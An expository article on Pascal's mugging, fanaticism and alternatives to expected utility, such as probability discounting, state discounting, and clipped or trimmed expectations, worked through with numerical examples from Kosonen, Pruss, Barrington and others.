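# Expectation operators that resist Pascal's mugging

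## Expected utility and Pascal's mugging

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what the outcomes of its choices will be. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the largest total. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which this rule seems to go wrong. A stranger promises something of enormous value in return for the agent's wallet. The agent thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but handing over the wallet still has the higher total. Some philosophers reply that the agent has misjudged the probability, and others that no outcome can be worth so much. Other proposals keep both numbers but replace the expectation, which is the probability-weighted sum, with another operator, meaning a rule that turns a distribution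 of values into a single number.

### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it represents what an agent gets by choosing an option. Each outcome has a utility, a real number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's lights. If a lottery L has outcomes with utilities u₁, …, uₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

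*Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen, 2025) illustrates the rule with three charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is 10 lives in expectation, so an agent that counts each life as one unit gives to B rather than A, although B will probably save nobody. Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. That is also 10 lives in expectation, so the rule ranks Z equal to B. Many people who would happily give to B balk at giving to Z.

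The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts constructivists, for whom an agent's preferences define its utilities, with realists, who also accept other evidence of them, such as introspection. If utilities were only the numbers whose expectation the agent already maximises, a proposal to average them differently would make no sense, so such a proposal needs a scale defined in some other way. The literature on the mugging usually uses lives saved or happy days of life.

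### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes. A fourth arrow takes the construction one level further.

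Yudkowsky chose the number 3↑↑↑↑3 to exploit Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. A very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming that many victims makes the threat only a little less probable, which is far too little to offset the number of victims. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would give what Yudkowsky describes as pretty much still 3↑↑↑↑3. He was thinking of an AI built to calculate this way, since a person would dismiss the mugger but a program would act on the result. He said that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he left the problem open.

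*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer, in a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet now and promises to bring him a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that he thinks the man is far less likely to bring 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the wallet is worth one happy day, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days makes the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected surplus of nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

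The argument depends on two stipulations. First, Pascal's utility is unbounded and proportional to happy days, so a larger promise always counts for proportionally more. Second, everything on offer is finite, so Pascal cannot attribute the result to the oddities of infinity, as he might with the infinite reward in the historical Pascal's wager. Bostrom's version also rules out a response that Yudkowsky's allows. As *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out, an agent can commit in advance to ignoring all blackmail, but that doesn't help against someone who offers a reward.

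Let c be the utility lost by accepting the mugger's offer, p the probability that the mugger delivers, and U the promised payoff. Accepting has the higher expected utility whenever pU > c, or equivalently U > c/p. For any positive p, however small, c/p is finite, so if utility has no upper bound, the mugger can name a payoff above it.

On one view, Pascal's mistake was to state the probability p before hearing the mugger's promise. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay that credits this objection to Peter Baumann, works out what follows if p falls as the promised payoff U rises. The result depends on how fast p falls. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ divided by the square root of U. The expected payoff is then 10⁻⁶ times the square root of U, which still grows without limit. If paying the mugger costs 5 units, any promise above 2.5 × 10¹³ makes the expected payoff larger than the cost. If p falls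 in inverse proportion to U, the expected payoff stays constant and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If p falls faster than that, the expected payoff shrinks as the promise grows.

The same essay separates two problems that the story combines: what the agent should believe about the mugger, and how it should weigh what it believes. Sceptical priors, which make the probability shrink as the promise grows, address the first problem. An operator that replaces the expectation addresses the second, and one can judge it only after settling the probability. The second problem would remain even if every actual mugger were exposed as a fraud. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger claims no magic and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. High stakes alone do not make a case a Pascal's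 mugging, and the EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people misapply the term to cases whose probabilities are not small.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism. Kosonen formulates it as the view that for any finite utility u and any probability p above zero, there is some utility U large enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Expected utility theory with unbounded utilities implies fanaticism, because the gamble has a higher expected utility than u whenever U is greater than u/p.

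An agent can arrive at a fanatical choice by steps that each look reasonable. Kosonen retells a case from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which a person with one year to live meets the devil, who offers ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade offers ten times as many years for slightly more risk, which multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After about 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and almost certainly dies soon after. Stopping after ten trades would have given them a probability of about 0.99 of living ten billion years.

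### Two test cases

Two cases, with fixed numbers, bring out how an operator treats small probabilities.

In one version of Pascal's mugging, an agent can give up 5 units of utility for a 10⁻²⁰ probability of gaining 10³⁰ units. Refusing yields 0 for certain, while accepting almost always yields −5 but has an expected utility of about 10¹⁰. An agent that accepted once a second for the age of the universe, roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, would have less than half a per cent chance of winning even once. The probability is given as part of the example, so the only dispute is over how the agent should weigh it against the size of the gain.

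**The St Petersburg game.** Someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player receives 2ⁿ units. The probability of that outcome is 2⁻ⁿ, so every possible outcome adds exactly 1 to the expectation:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

An expected utility maximiser would give up any finite amount to play the game, even though it pays 2 with probability 1/2 and at most 4 with probability 3/4.

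According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice version of the St. Petersburg game in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the paradox its name. Nicolaus considered ignoring the improbable outcomes. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli argued instead that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. Their answer resolves the paradox when the prizes are money, but Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back, and modern versions state the prizes in utility.

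The cases strain expected utility in different ways. In the Mugging, a single outcome accounts for the whole value, which is finite. In the St Petersburg game, each outcome contributes one unit, but there are infinitely many outcomes. The first 40 contribute 40 units in total, and the rest, which together have less than one chance in a trillion of occurring, contribute infinitely many. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, cited in the encyclopedia's entry, observe that any option with a non-zero chance of leading to the game also has infinite expected utility. An agent that cannot wholly rule the game out may therefore find that all its options have the same infinite value.

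### The quantile function

Writing the expectation in terms of quantiles makes it easier to see what an operator changes. If a lottery pays 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.2, we can place these outcomes along a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, giving each a length equal to its probability. The quantile function Q(p) is the utility at point p on that line. More exactly, it is the lowest utility level that the lottery stays at or below with probability at least p. In this example, Q(0.3) is 0, the median Q(0.5) is 10, and Q(0.9) is 100.

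| Stretch of the line | Length | Height Q(p) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Whole line | 1 | | 24 |

The area under the steps is 24, which is also the expected utility, since length times height is just probability times utility. The identity does not depend on the number of steps. If an agent picks a point on the line at random and receives the utility above it, the agent is in effect playing the lottery. Expected utility is therefore the average height of the line:

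EU(L) = ∫₀¹ Q(p) dp.

The encyclopedia's entry describes this construction for the St Petersburg game, using a dart instead of a coin. A dart that lands in the left half of the line wins 2, one in the next quarter wins 4, one in the next eighth wins 8, and so on.

For an agent that accepts the Mugging, Q(p) is flat at −5 until the last 10⁻²⁰ of the line, where it jumps to 10³⁰. If the line reached from the Earth to the Sun, the winning stretch would be about 1.5 nanometres long, and nearly all the area under Q(p) would lie above that stretch. Operators that resist the mugging change this area, or the utilities and probabilities that produce it. An operator may cut off the end of the line, lower the height there, use the height at one point instead of the average, or stretch some parts of the line and shrink others.

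### Axioms and dominance

Any such change violates at least one principle that many decision theorists regard as a requirement of rationality. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Two of the axioms require that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences are transitive. An operator that ranks lotteries by giving each a single number satisfies both. If no utility function yields the same ranking by expected utility, the operator must violate at least one of the other two axioms, Continuity and Independence.

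Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries ranked best, middle and worst, the agent finds some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. In the Mugging, an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between refusing and accepting when the chance of the prize is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. If the prize is instead a ticket to the St Petersburg game, no probability makes the agent indifferent, because any positive chance of the ticket is better than refusing and a zero chance is worse. Unbounded utility is compatible with Continuity for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but not once games like this one are included.

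Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. The Independence axiom requires it still to choose A if a coin toss will determine whether it gets the lottery it chose or a third lottery, C. The same holds for any other odds. The rationale is that C is the same whichever lottery the agent chooses, so it gives no reason to switch. Because of Independence, raising an outcome's probability from 0 to 1% matters as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

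Dominance principles are weaker and harder to reject. Under statewise dominance, one option is better than another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game for every possible sequence of coin tosses, so it is plainly better. Yet both games have infinite expected utility, so expected utility does not rank one above the other.

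Stochastic dominance compares lotteries by the probabilities of their outcomes, ignoring which state leads to which outcome. One lottery is better than another if, for every utility level, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. In Kosonen's example, an even chance of saving one life or three dominates an even chance of saving one life or two. This holds even if the two options depend on different coins, in which case a state-by-state comparison may favour neither. In the quantile picture, the better lottery's steps are never below the other's and are above them somewhere.

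Neither principle ranks the options in the Mugging. The line for refusing is flat at 0. The line for accepting is at −5 for almost its whole length and far above 0 at the very end. Two agents who both respect dominance can disagree about whether to pay because they disagree about how much the last 10⁻²⁰ of the line should count.

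## Treating small probabilities as zero

The oldest remedy for fanaticism is to leave sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the calculation. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. The rules that grew out of this remark are now called probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting. An agent that follows one of them picks a threshold ε, treats probabilities below ε as zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that the most natural ways of making this idea precise all lead to choices that are hard to defend.

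### Choosing the threshold

Buffon, the French naturalist, argued in 1777 that some outcomes are so improbable as to be "morally impossible". He set the threshold at 1/10,000 because a 56-year-old man who believes himself healthy does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours, and mortality tables put the odds against it at 10,189 to 1. Condorcet instead used the difference between a 47-year-old man's risk of dying on a given day and a 37-year-old's, 1/144,768, which he took to be negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon moves from what people do ignore to what they ought to ignore, which works only if everyday reactions to risk are rational. Condorcet's threshold depends on the same assumption.

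Other writers have considered how rarely long runs of tails occur. A run of twenty tails has a probability of about one in a million, and *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) reports that even long simulations of the game hardly ever produce a longer one. Bradley Monton, who argued in 2019 that rationality requires discounting, is more cautious. He ignores a run of fifty tails, which gives him a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he thinks that each agent may choose their own. He favours discounting because people live only once, and maximising expected utility can make it very probable that their life goes badly. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, reports Monton's example of someone with 1,000 days to live who can trade some of them for a St Petersburg game that awards days of life and stops after at most 999 tosses. The game's expected value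 is 999 days, but anyone who gives up 999 days to play has a 7/8 chance of being left with fewer than ten.

Nicholas J. J. Smith had made a weaker claim in 2014, that every lottery has some positive ε such that an agent may ignore outcomes less probable than ε without being irrational. ε can differ between lotteries, since a single value would let an agent ignore half a million one-in-a-million events that together matter a great deal. Smith argues that decision theory already tells agents to ignore outcomes of probability zero, and that no norm that mentions an exact value can demand infinite precision. A cook following a recipe for 200 grams of flour, for example, may use 201. He concludes that agents may also ignore outcomes whose probabilities fall within some margin above zero.

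The encyclopedia's entry points out that a permission is too weak for the St Petersburg game. On Smith's view, an agent who declines to use it and pays a fortune to play does nothing wrong. The permission is also hard to strengthen into a requirement, because the probabilities of coin tosses are known exactly and being precise about them takes no extra effort. The analogy with the cook fails for the Mugging too. One extra gram is harmless because it barely affects the cake, whereas the outcome inside the margin accounts for nearly all of the Mugging's expected utility. As Kosonen notes, Smith allows that the permission might not extend to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, in which case it would not apply to the Mugging.

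Kaj Sotala, in an online discussion of Pascal's mugging, proposed setting the threshold by what an agent can expect to happen in a lifetime. The rationale is that maximising expected utility works because gains and losses average out over many bets, which cannot happen with a bet the agent will almost certainly never win. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 80 years has about a 3% chance of winning at least once. The proposal doesn't settle whether 3% is low enough to ignore, and Sotala conceded that it still contains an arbitrary parameter.

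The *de minimis* principle of risk analysis allows regulators to disregard a risk that is small enough. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no threshold makes the principle acceptable. They begin with three proposals for setting the threshold that the philosopher Martin Peterson had already criticised. A fixed limit of 10⁻⁶ is arbitrary, because a risk of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶ is not importantly different. Natural levels of risk make a poor standard, because some natural risks, such as radon, are serious. Ignoring risks whose effects science could never detect is no better, because it treats equal increases in risk differently. A substance that raises the risk of death from 0 to 0.5% leaves identifiable victims, but the effects of one that raises it from 10% to 10.5% cannot be distinguished from random variation.

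Peterson settles for a vague limit and assumes nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether the risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In a population of 10²⁰, it would kill about a hundred million people.

If the limit depends on the number of people exposed, someone has to decide which people to count together. Suppose that a one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible for a group of up to 1,000 people, and that ten thousand towns of 1,000 people each consider allowing a new chemical. Every town finds the risk negligible. Across all the towns, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000. A regulator who decides for the whole population avoids this result, but must then also consider the other chemicals people will introduce over the long run. Nobody can do that, and a principle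 that requires it no longer saves effort. The same accumulation is also a problem for a single agent who faces a small risk many times.

*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) defended the principle as a useful way of handling risk in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responded to it. A shortcut can be useful if it usually agrees with a full calculation. But then the full calculation determines the right choice, and the two disagree in the Mugging.

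### Naive discounting

An agent cannot simply delete the negligible outcomes of a lottery, because the probabilities of the others would then add up to less than one. Smith's solution is to condition on the supposition that some non-negligible outcome occurs, which means dividing each remaining probability by the total of those that remain. If S is the set of outcomes whose probability is at least ε, the value of a lottery becomes

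V(L) = (sum of pᵢuᵢ over S) ÷ (sum of pᵢ over S).

Kosonen calls this rule naive discounting. For now, let two outcomes count as the same if they have the same utility.

In the Mugging, the 10⁻²⁰ chance of the prize is below all the thresholds mentioned so far. Accepting therefore scores −5 and refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses. In the St Petersburg game, each remaining outcome contributes one unit before rescaling, and the rescaling hardly changes the total. The game is worth about 13 units with Buffon's threshold, 17 with Condorcet's and 50 with Monton's. Buffon's threshold is more than a hundred billion times Monton's, but the values differ by less than a factor of four.

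The exact threshold can matter more with a mugger. In Bostrom's story, Pascal put the chance that the mugger would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, about a fifth of Monton's threshold. If the mugger had seemed ten times as credible, that chance would have been above the threshold, and he could then have named a payoff large enough to get the wallet.

The rule also makes an agent ignore some improvements. An agent who uses naive discounting is indifferent between nothing and a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 with a probability below ε and nothing otherwise. This violates statewise dominance, because the ticket is never worse and might be much better. Lundgren and Stefánsson make the same complaint about small risks, with an example that *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* develops further. An analyst must rank playground paints by health risk. Two are identical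 except that one adds a *de minimis* risk of cancer. If the analyst ignores that risk, the paints rank equally, and children may end up with the worse one. Barrington adds that an agent who discounts this way is indifferent between a tiny risk of disaster and a much smaller one, and between a tiny risk of a disaster and the same risk of a far greater one.

According to Kosonen, Monton responds that agents should first reject any option that another option dominates, and discount small probabilities only when choosing among the rest. This gives the right answer about the ticket and the paints, though Kosonen finds filters of this kind ad hoc. It also stops working if the safer paint costs even a penny more. Neither paint then dominates the other, and an analyst who ignores the risk of cancer will choose the cheaper one.

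Monton also argues that dominance cannot count against discounting, since expected utility theory violates it too. Suppose a dart with an infinitely fine tip is equally likely to hit any point on a board. The probability of hitting a given point is zero, so a prize for hitting it adds nothing to a lottery's expected utility, even though the dart could land there. Kosonen agrees that expected utility theory has this defect. But the defect arises there only for events of probability exactly zero, while discounting extends it to every event whose probability is below the threshold, including some that happen to somebody every day.

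### Lexical discounting

Kosonen's next rule, lexical discounting, gives small probabilities a minor role instead of none. An agent ranks options by their value V and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. The agent now prefers the free ticket to no ticket, and the safer paint to the other.

However, fanaticism returns whenever there is a tie. Suppose an agent must give up 5 units for one of two gambles. The first has a 10⁻⁶ chance of winning 10¹⁵ units, and the second has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of winning 10³⁰. With Buffon's threshold, both gambles score −5, so the agent falls back on expected utility and chooses the second, whose expected utility is about ten times as large. Kosonen suggests that a series of thresholds, in which more probable outcomes always take priority over less probable ones, might help.

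A worse problem does not involve ties at all. To keep the arithmetic simple, Kosonen sets the threshold at an implausibly high 0.03 and treats each dollar as one unit of utility. Lotteries A and B pay as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is the same as A except that it pays $90 more in state 2, so B is better. But the chance of winning $100 is only 0.01 with A and 0.02 with B, and the agent ignores it in both cases. That leaves A with a 0.5 chance of $10 and a 0.49 chance of nothing, which is worth 0.5/0.99 × 10, or about 5.05. It leaves B with a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.49 chance of nothing, which is worth 5, so the agent chooses A.

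Raising the prize in state 2 lowers the lottery's score. When state 2 paid $10, its probability counted towards the chance of winning $10, which was well above the threshold. Now that it pays $100, its probability counts towards the chance of winning $100, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it. Tie-breaking does not help, because 5.05 and 5 are not tied.

### State discounting

In that example, the agent ignored only state 3 when it valued A, but ignored both states 2 and 3 when it valued B. State discounting removes this mismatch by ignoring improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. The agent then ignores states 2 and 3 for both lotteries, so A and B tie at 5. It breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility and chooses B, which has 6.9 to A's 6.

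This rule needs a way of dividing the world into states. Kosonen suggests treating two situations as one state if each option being compared has the same value in both. The division then depends on which options the agent compares. Under pairwise state discounting, the agent compares two options at a time and makes a new division for each pair.

Her example uses a threshold of 0.02 and a random number from 1 to 100. Lottery X pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise. Lottery Y pays $10 whatever the number. Lottery Z pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and $1 otherwise.

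| Comparison | States | Ignored | Scores | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1–2; 3–100 | none | X 20, Y 10 | X |
| Y and Z | 1; 2–100 | 1 | Y 10, Z 1 | Y |
| Z and X | 1; 2; 3–100 | 1 and 2 | Z 1, X 0 | Z |

The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so whichever of the three it picks, it prefers another. The cycle arises because X pays the same amount whether the number is 1 or 2, and so does Y. When the agent compares X with Y, those two numbers form a single state with a probability of 0.02, which is just enough to count. Z pays different amounts on 1 and 2, so comparing X with Z splits that state in half, and both halves fall below the threshold.

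Set-dependent state discounting avoids a cycle among the available options by using one list of states for all of them. When X, Y and Z are all available, the agent ignores the numbers 1 and 2 and chooses Y. But if Z, which the agent did not want, is removed, the numbers 1 and 2 merge into a single state that the agent does not ignore. X's score then rises from 0 to 20, and the agent switches from Y to X. This violates what economists call contraction consistency, the principle that an option acceptable in a larger set remains acceptable when other options are removed.

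Neither version respects stochastic dominance. Kosonen reuses the prizes of A and B but attaches them to two separate coins. The coin for A lands heads with probability 0.5 and pays $10, lands tails with probability 0.49 and pays nothing, and lands on its edge with probability 0.01 and pays $100. The coin for B has probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 for the same prizes. Any state in which either coin lands on its edge is too improbable to count. With those states ignored, A again scores about 5.05 and B scores 5, although both give the same chance of at least $10 and B gives twice the chance of $100. State discounting favoured B when a single event settled both lotteries, even though each lottery had the same prizes and probabilities as it has here.

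One could instead use baseline state discounting, which compares each option separately with a fixed baseline, such as receiving nothing for certain. The states for one option then no longer depend on the other options available. But a baseline that pays the same everywhere doesn't distinguish between states, so the states for each option are just its outcomes. Kosonen shows that the first example still applies unchanged. Let A pay $10 on the numbers 1 to 50 and $100 on 51, and let B pay $10 on 1 to 49 and $100 on 50 and 51. The agent ignores 51 for A and ignores 50 and 51 for B, so it values A at $5.05 and B at $5 and prefers A.

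### When every outcome is negligible

All of these rules compare the probability of an outcome or state with a threshold, but that probability depends on how finely one describes the outcome or state. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards. Each order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, far below any proposed threshold, yet one of them must occur.

Grouping outcomes by their utility solves the problem with the cards, provided that nobody cares about their order, but it does not solve the problem with a lottery in *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022). The player draws a random integer K between −1 and some large number N, and receives K dollars. If N is 10,000, the player wins about $5,000 on average and can lose at most a dollar. But each value of K has a different utility and a probability of 1 in 10,002, just below Buffon's threshold,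 so naive discounting removes every outcome and leaves none to average.

Kosonen considers letting the agent lower the threshold until at least one outcome is no longer ignored. This would work for Pruss's lottery, but only because all its outcomes are equally probable. If losing a dollar were very slightly more probable than each of the other outcomes, the agent would count only that loss and value the whole lottery at −1. And if every point on a dartboard carries a different prize, each outcome has probability zero, so no positive threshold is low enough.

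Fine distinctions between outcomes can also lead an agent to ignore serious risks. In Barrington's example, two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray and hitting an occupied building. Both treat probabilities below 0.003 as zero. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he has to take the risk into account. Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. She faces two possible accidents with a probability of 0.002 each, so she ignores both and fires. Barrington stresses that the problem doesn't come from a careless description, since Doris's situation really does contain one more possible outcome. With enough possible buildings, each containing a different number of civilians, she could ignore any risk of killing civilians, however large.

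One repair is to limit the total probability that an agent may ignore, so that many small possibilities cannot add up to a large one. Pruss replies that this rule doesn't determine which possibilities to ignore. Suppose the agent may ignore a total of 1% in his lottery with N = 10,000. Ignoring the lowest payoffs first leaves an average of about $5,050, while ignoring the highest first leaves about $4,950. The choice matters more in the Mugging, where an agent who starts with the worst outcome uses up the whole allowance on the loss of 5 units and still counts the enormous prize. Pruss's own proposal, a form of clipping, is to work inwards from both ends of the distribution, using half of the allowance at each.

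This requires the agent to order the outcomes first, as the quantile function does, and the ordering also fixes the problem in comparing A and B. On the line from 0 to 1, A and B differ only between 0.98 and 0.99, where the height is 10 for A and 100 for B. Naive discounting deletes the last 0.01 of the line for A but the last 0.02 for B, so it deletes the stretch from 0.98 to 0.99 only because B's height there is greater. If a rule cuts or flattens the same stretches of the line for every lottery, improving an outcome can never lower the score.

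## Clipped and trimmed expectations

An agent that clips a lottery flattens the bottom ε and the top ε of the line to its height at each cut, then averages as usual. An agent that trims a lottery removes both ends and averages the rest. The literature uses the two words inconsistently. Pruss, for example, calls his procedure trimming, although it flattens the ends instead of removing them.

### Armstrong's rule

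Stuart Armstrong described a clipping rule in *Anti-Pascaline agent* (2015), a post about controlling AI systems. He had considered putting a bound on utility, but he thought that high utility causes trouble only when it comes with low probability. His agent chooses among policies, meaning complete plans for every decision it will ever face, and it uses a small number ε that he calls its precision. The procedure has five steps:

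1. For a policy M, work out how probable each level of utility is if the agent adopts M.
2. Find max(M), the lowest number for which the probability of getting that much utility or more is at most ε.
3. Find min(M), the highest number for which the probability of getting that much utility or less is at most ε.
4. Replace every utility above max(M) with max(M) and every utility below min(M) with min(M), and take the ordinary expectation.
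5. Do the same for every other policy, and adopt the policy with the highest result.

The limits depend on the policy. If a policy yields 10³⁰ units for certain, both limits are 10³⁰ and the agent counts the whole amount, but it counts none of the same prize when a policy offers it with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A fixed bound on utility would cap the prize at the same level in both cases.

Armstrong sees no fundamental reason to use the same ε at both ends. He also shows that an agent designing short-sighted subagents, which apply the rule to one decision at a time, may want to give them a higher, lower or equal ε. One commenter objected that an agent who wants such limits has misstated its utilities.

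### Where the cut falls

Step 2 has no solution in the Mugging. An agent that accepts is certain to get at least −5 and has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of getting more. With ε at 0.01, every number above −5 meets the condition in step 2, but −5 does not. There is no lowest number above −5, so max(M) does not exist. This problem is common in lotteries with discrete outcomes, because the probability of getting at least a given amount drops suddenly just above an outcome.

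The remedy is to use the infimum, which is the lower boundary of a set of numbers whether or not the boundary belongs to the set. The infimum of the numbers above −5 is −5. Pruss builds this into his version of 2022, in which the agent spends half of its allowance ε at each end:

T = inf{λ : P(U > λ) ≤ ε/2}

t = sup{λ : P(U < λ) ≤ ε/2}

Here U is the utility the agent receives, and the supremum, sup, is the upper boundary of a set. The agent replaces utilities above T with T and utilities below t with t, and then takes the expectation. Pruss uses the probability of getting more than λ, whereas Armstrong uses the probability of getting at least λ, so in Pruss's rule the boundary always belongs to the set. The chance of getting more than −5 in the Mugging is 10⁻²⁰, so −5 is in the set and T is −5. Once Armstrong's rule uses the infimum and the supremum, the two rules differ only in the probability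 they allow at each end, written ε from here on.

Pruss's lottery, which pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to 10,000, no longer loses all its outcomes. With an allowance of 0.5% at each end, the agent lowers the 50 highest payoffs to T = 9,950 and raises the 50 lowest to t = 49. The two changes cancel, so the lottery is worth its ordinary expectation of $4,999.50.

How finely the agent describes the outcomes now matters very little because, as Kosonen points out, dividing an outcome into more specific versions leaves it in the same place in the ordering. Barrington's commander Doris could ignore the danger of her missile test only because it was split between an accident that kills 99 people and one that kills 101. If she and Boris instead clip with ε = 0.003 and count each death as −1, Boris's 0.004 chance of killing 100 civilians scores −0.4. Doris treats the accident that kills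 101 as if it killed 99, so her risk scores −0.396.

### Adding up utility level by level

Kosonen arrives at a form of clipping by a different route, which she calls stochastic discounting. If a lottery has only positive utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and so on, its expected utility equals

P(U ≥ u₁) × u₁ + P(U ≥ u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + P(U ≥ u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Each term multiplies the increase from one level to the next by the probability of reaching at least the higher level. For the earlier lottery of 0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 90, which is again 24. On a graph of the quantile function, this means slicing the area under the steps horizontally instead of vertically.

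An agent that discounts small probabilities adds the terms in order and stops when the chance of reaching the next level falls below ε. If ε is 0.25, it stops after the first term and values the lottery at 6. Stopping at a level has the same effect as replacing all higher utilities with that level, because the chance of reaching a level includes the chance of exceeding it. The agent treats negative utilities the same way, working down from zero, and adds the two sums.

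Kosonen's rule works outwards from zero, so the value it gives a lottery can depend on where the zero point is set. Pruss's rule avoids this. Suppose a lottery pays 100 with probability 0.995 and 1 otherwise, and ε is 0.01. Pruss's rule raises the 1 to 100 and values the lottery at 100. Kosonen's rule gives 1 + 0.995 × 99 = 99.505, because the low payoff is positive and the agent is certain to receive at least that much. If the zero point moves up by 50, the payoffs become 50 and −49. An agent following Kosonen's rule then ignores the improbable loss and values the lottery at 0.995 × 50 = 49.75, which is 99.75 on the old scale.

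The zero point therefore has to represent a meaningful level. Kosonen distinguishes versions in which it is an objectively neutral level from those in which it is what the agent would otherwise have had. Pruss notes that his own procedure does not depend on the zero point or the size of the units. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes the clipped value in the same way and leaves the ranking the same.

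### Removing the tails

Kosonen takes her version of trimming from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), who call it tail discounting in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A payoff lies in the right tail of a lottery if the probability of getting that payoff or a better one is less than ε, and in the left tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a worse one is less than ε. All other payoffs are normal. In the simplest version, an agent ranks lotteries by their expectation conditional on getting a normal payoff, and uses the tails only to break ties.

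That version still ranks lotteries A and B wrongly, as lexical discounting did. A gives a 0.5 chance of $10 and a 0.01 chance of $100, while B gives a 0.49 chance of $10 and a 0.02 chance of $100. With ε at 0.03, the $100 lies in the right tail of both lotteries, so the agent ignores it and prefers A, the worse lottery.

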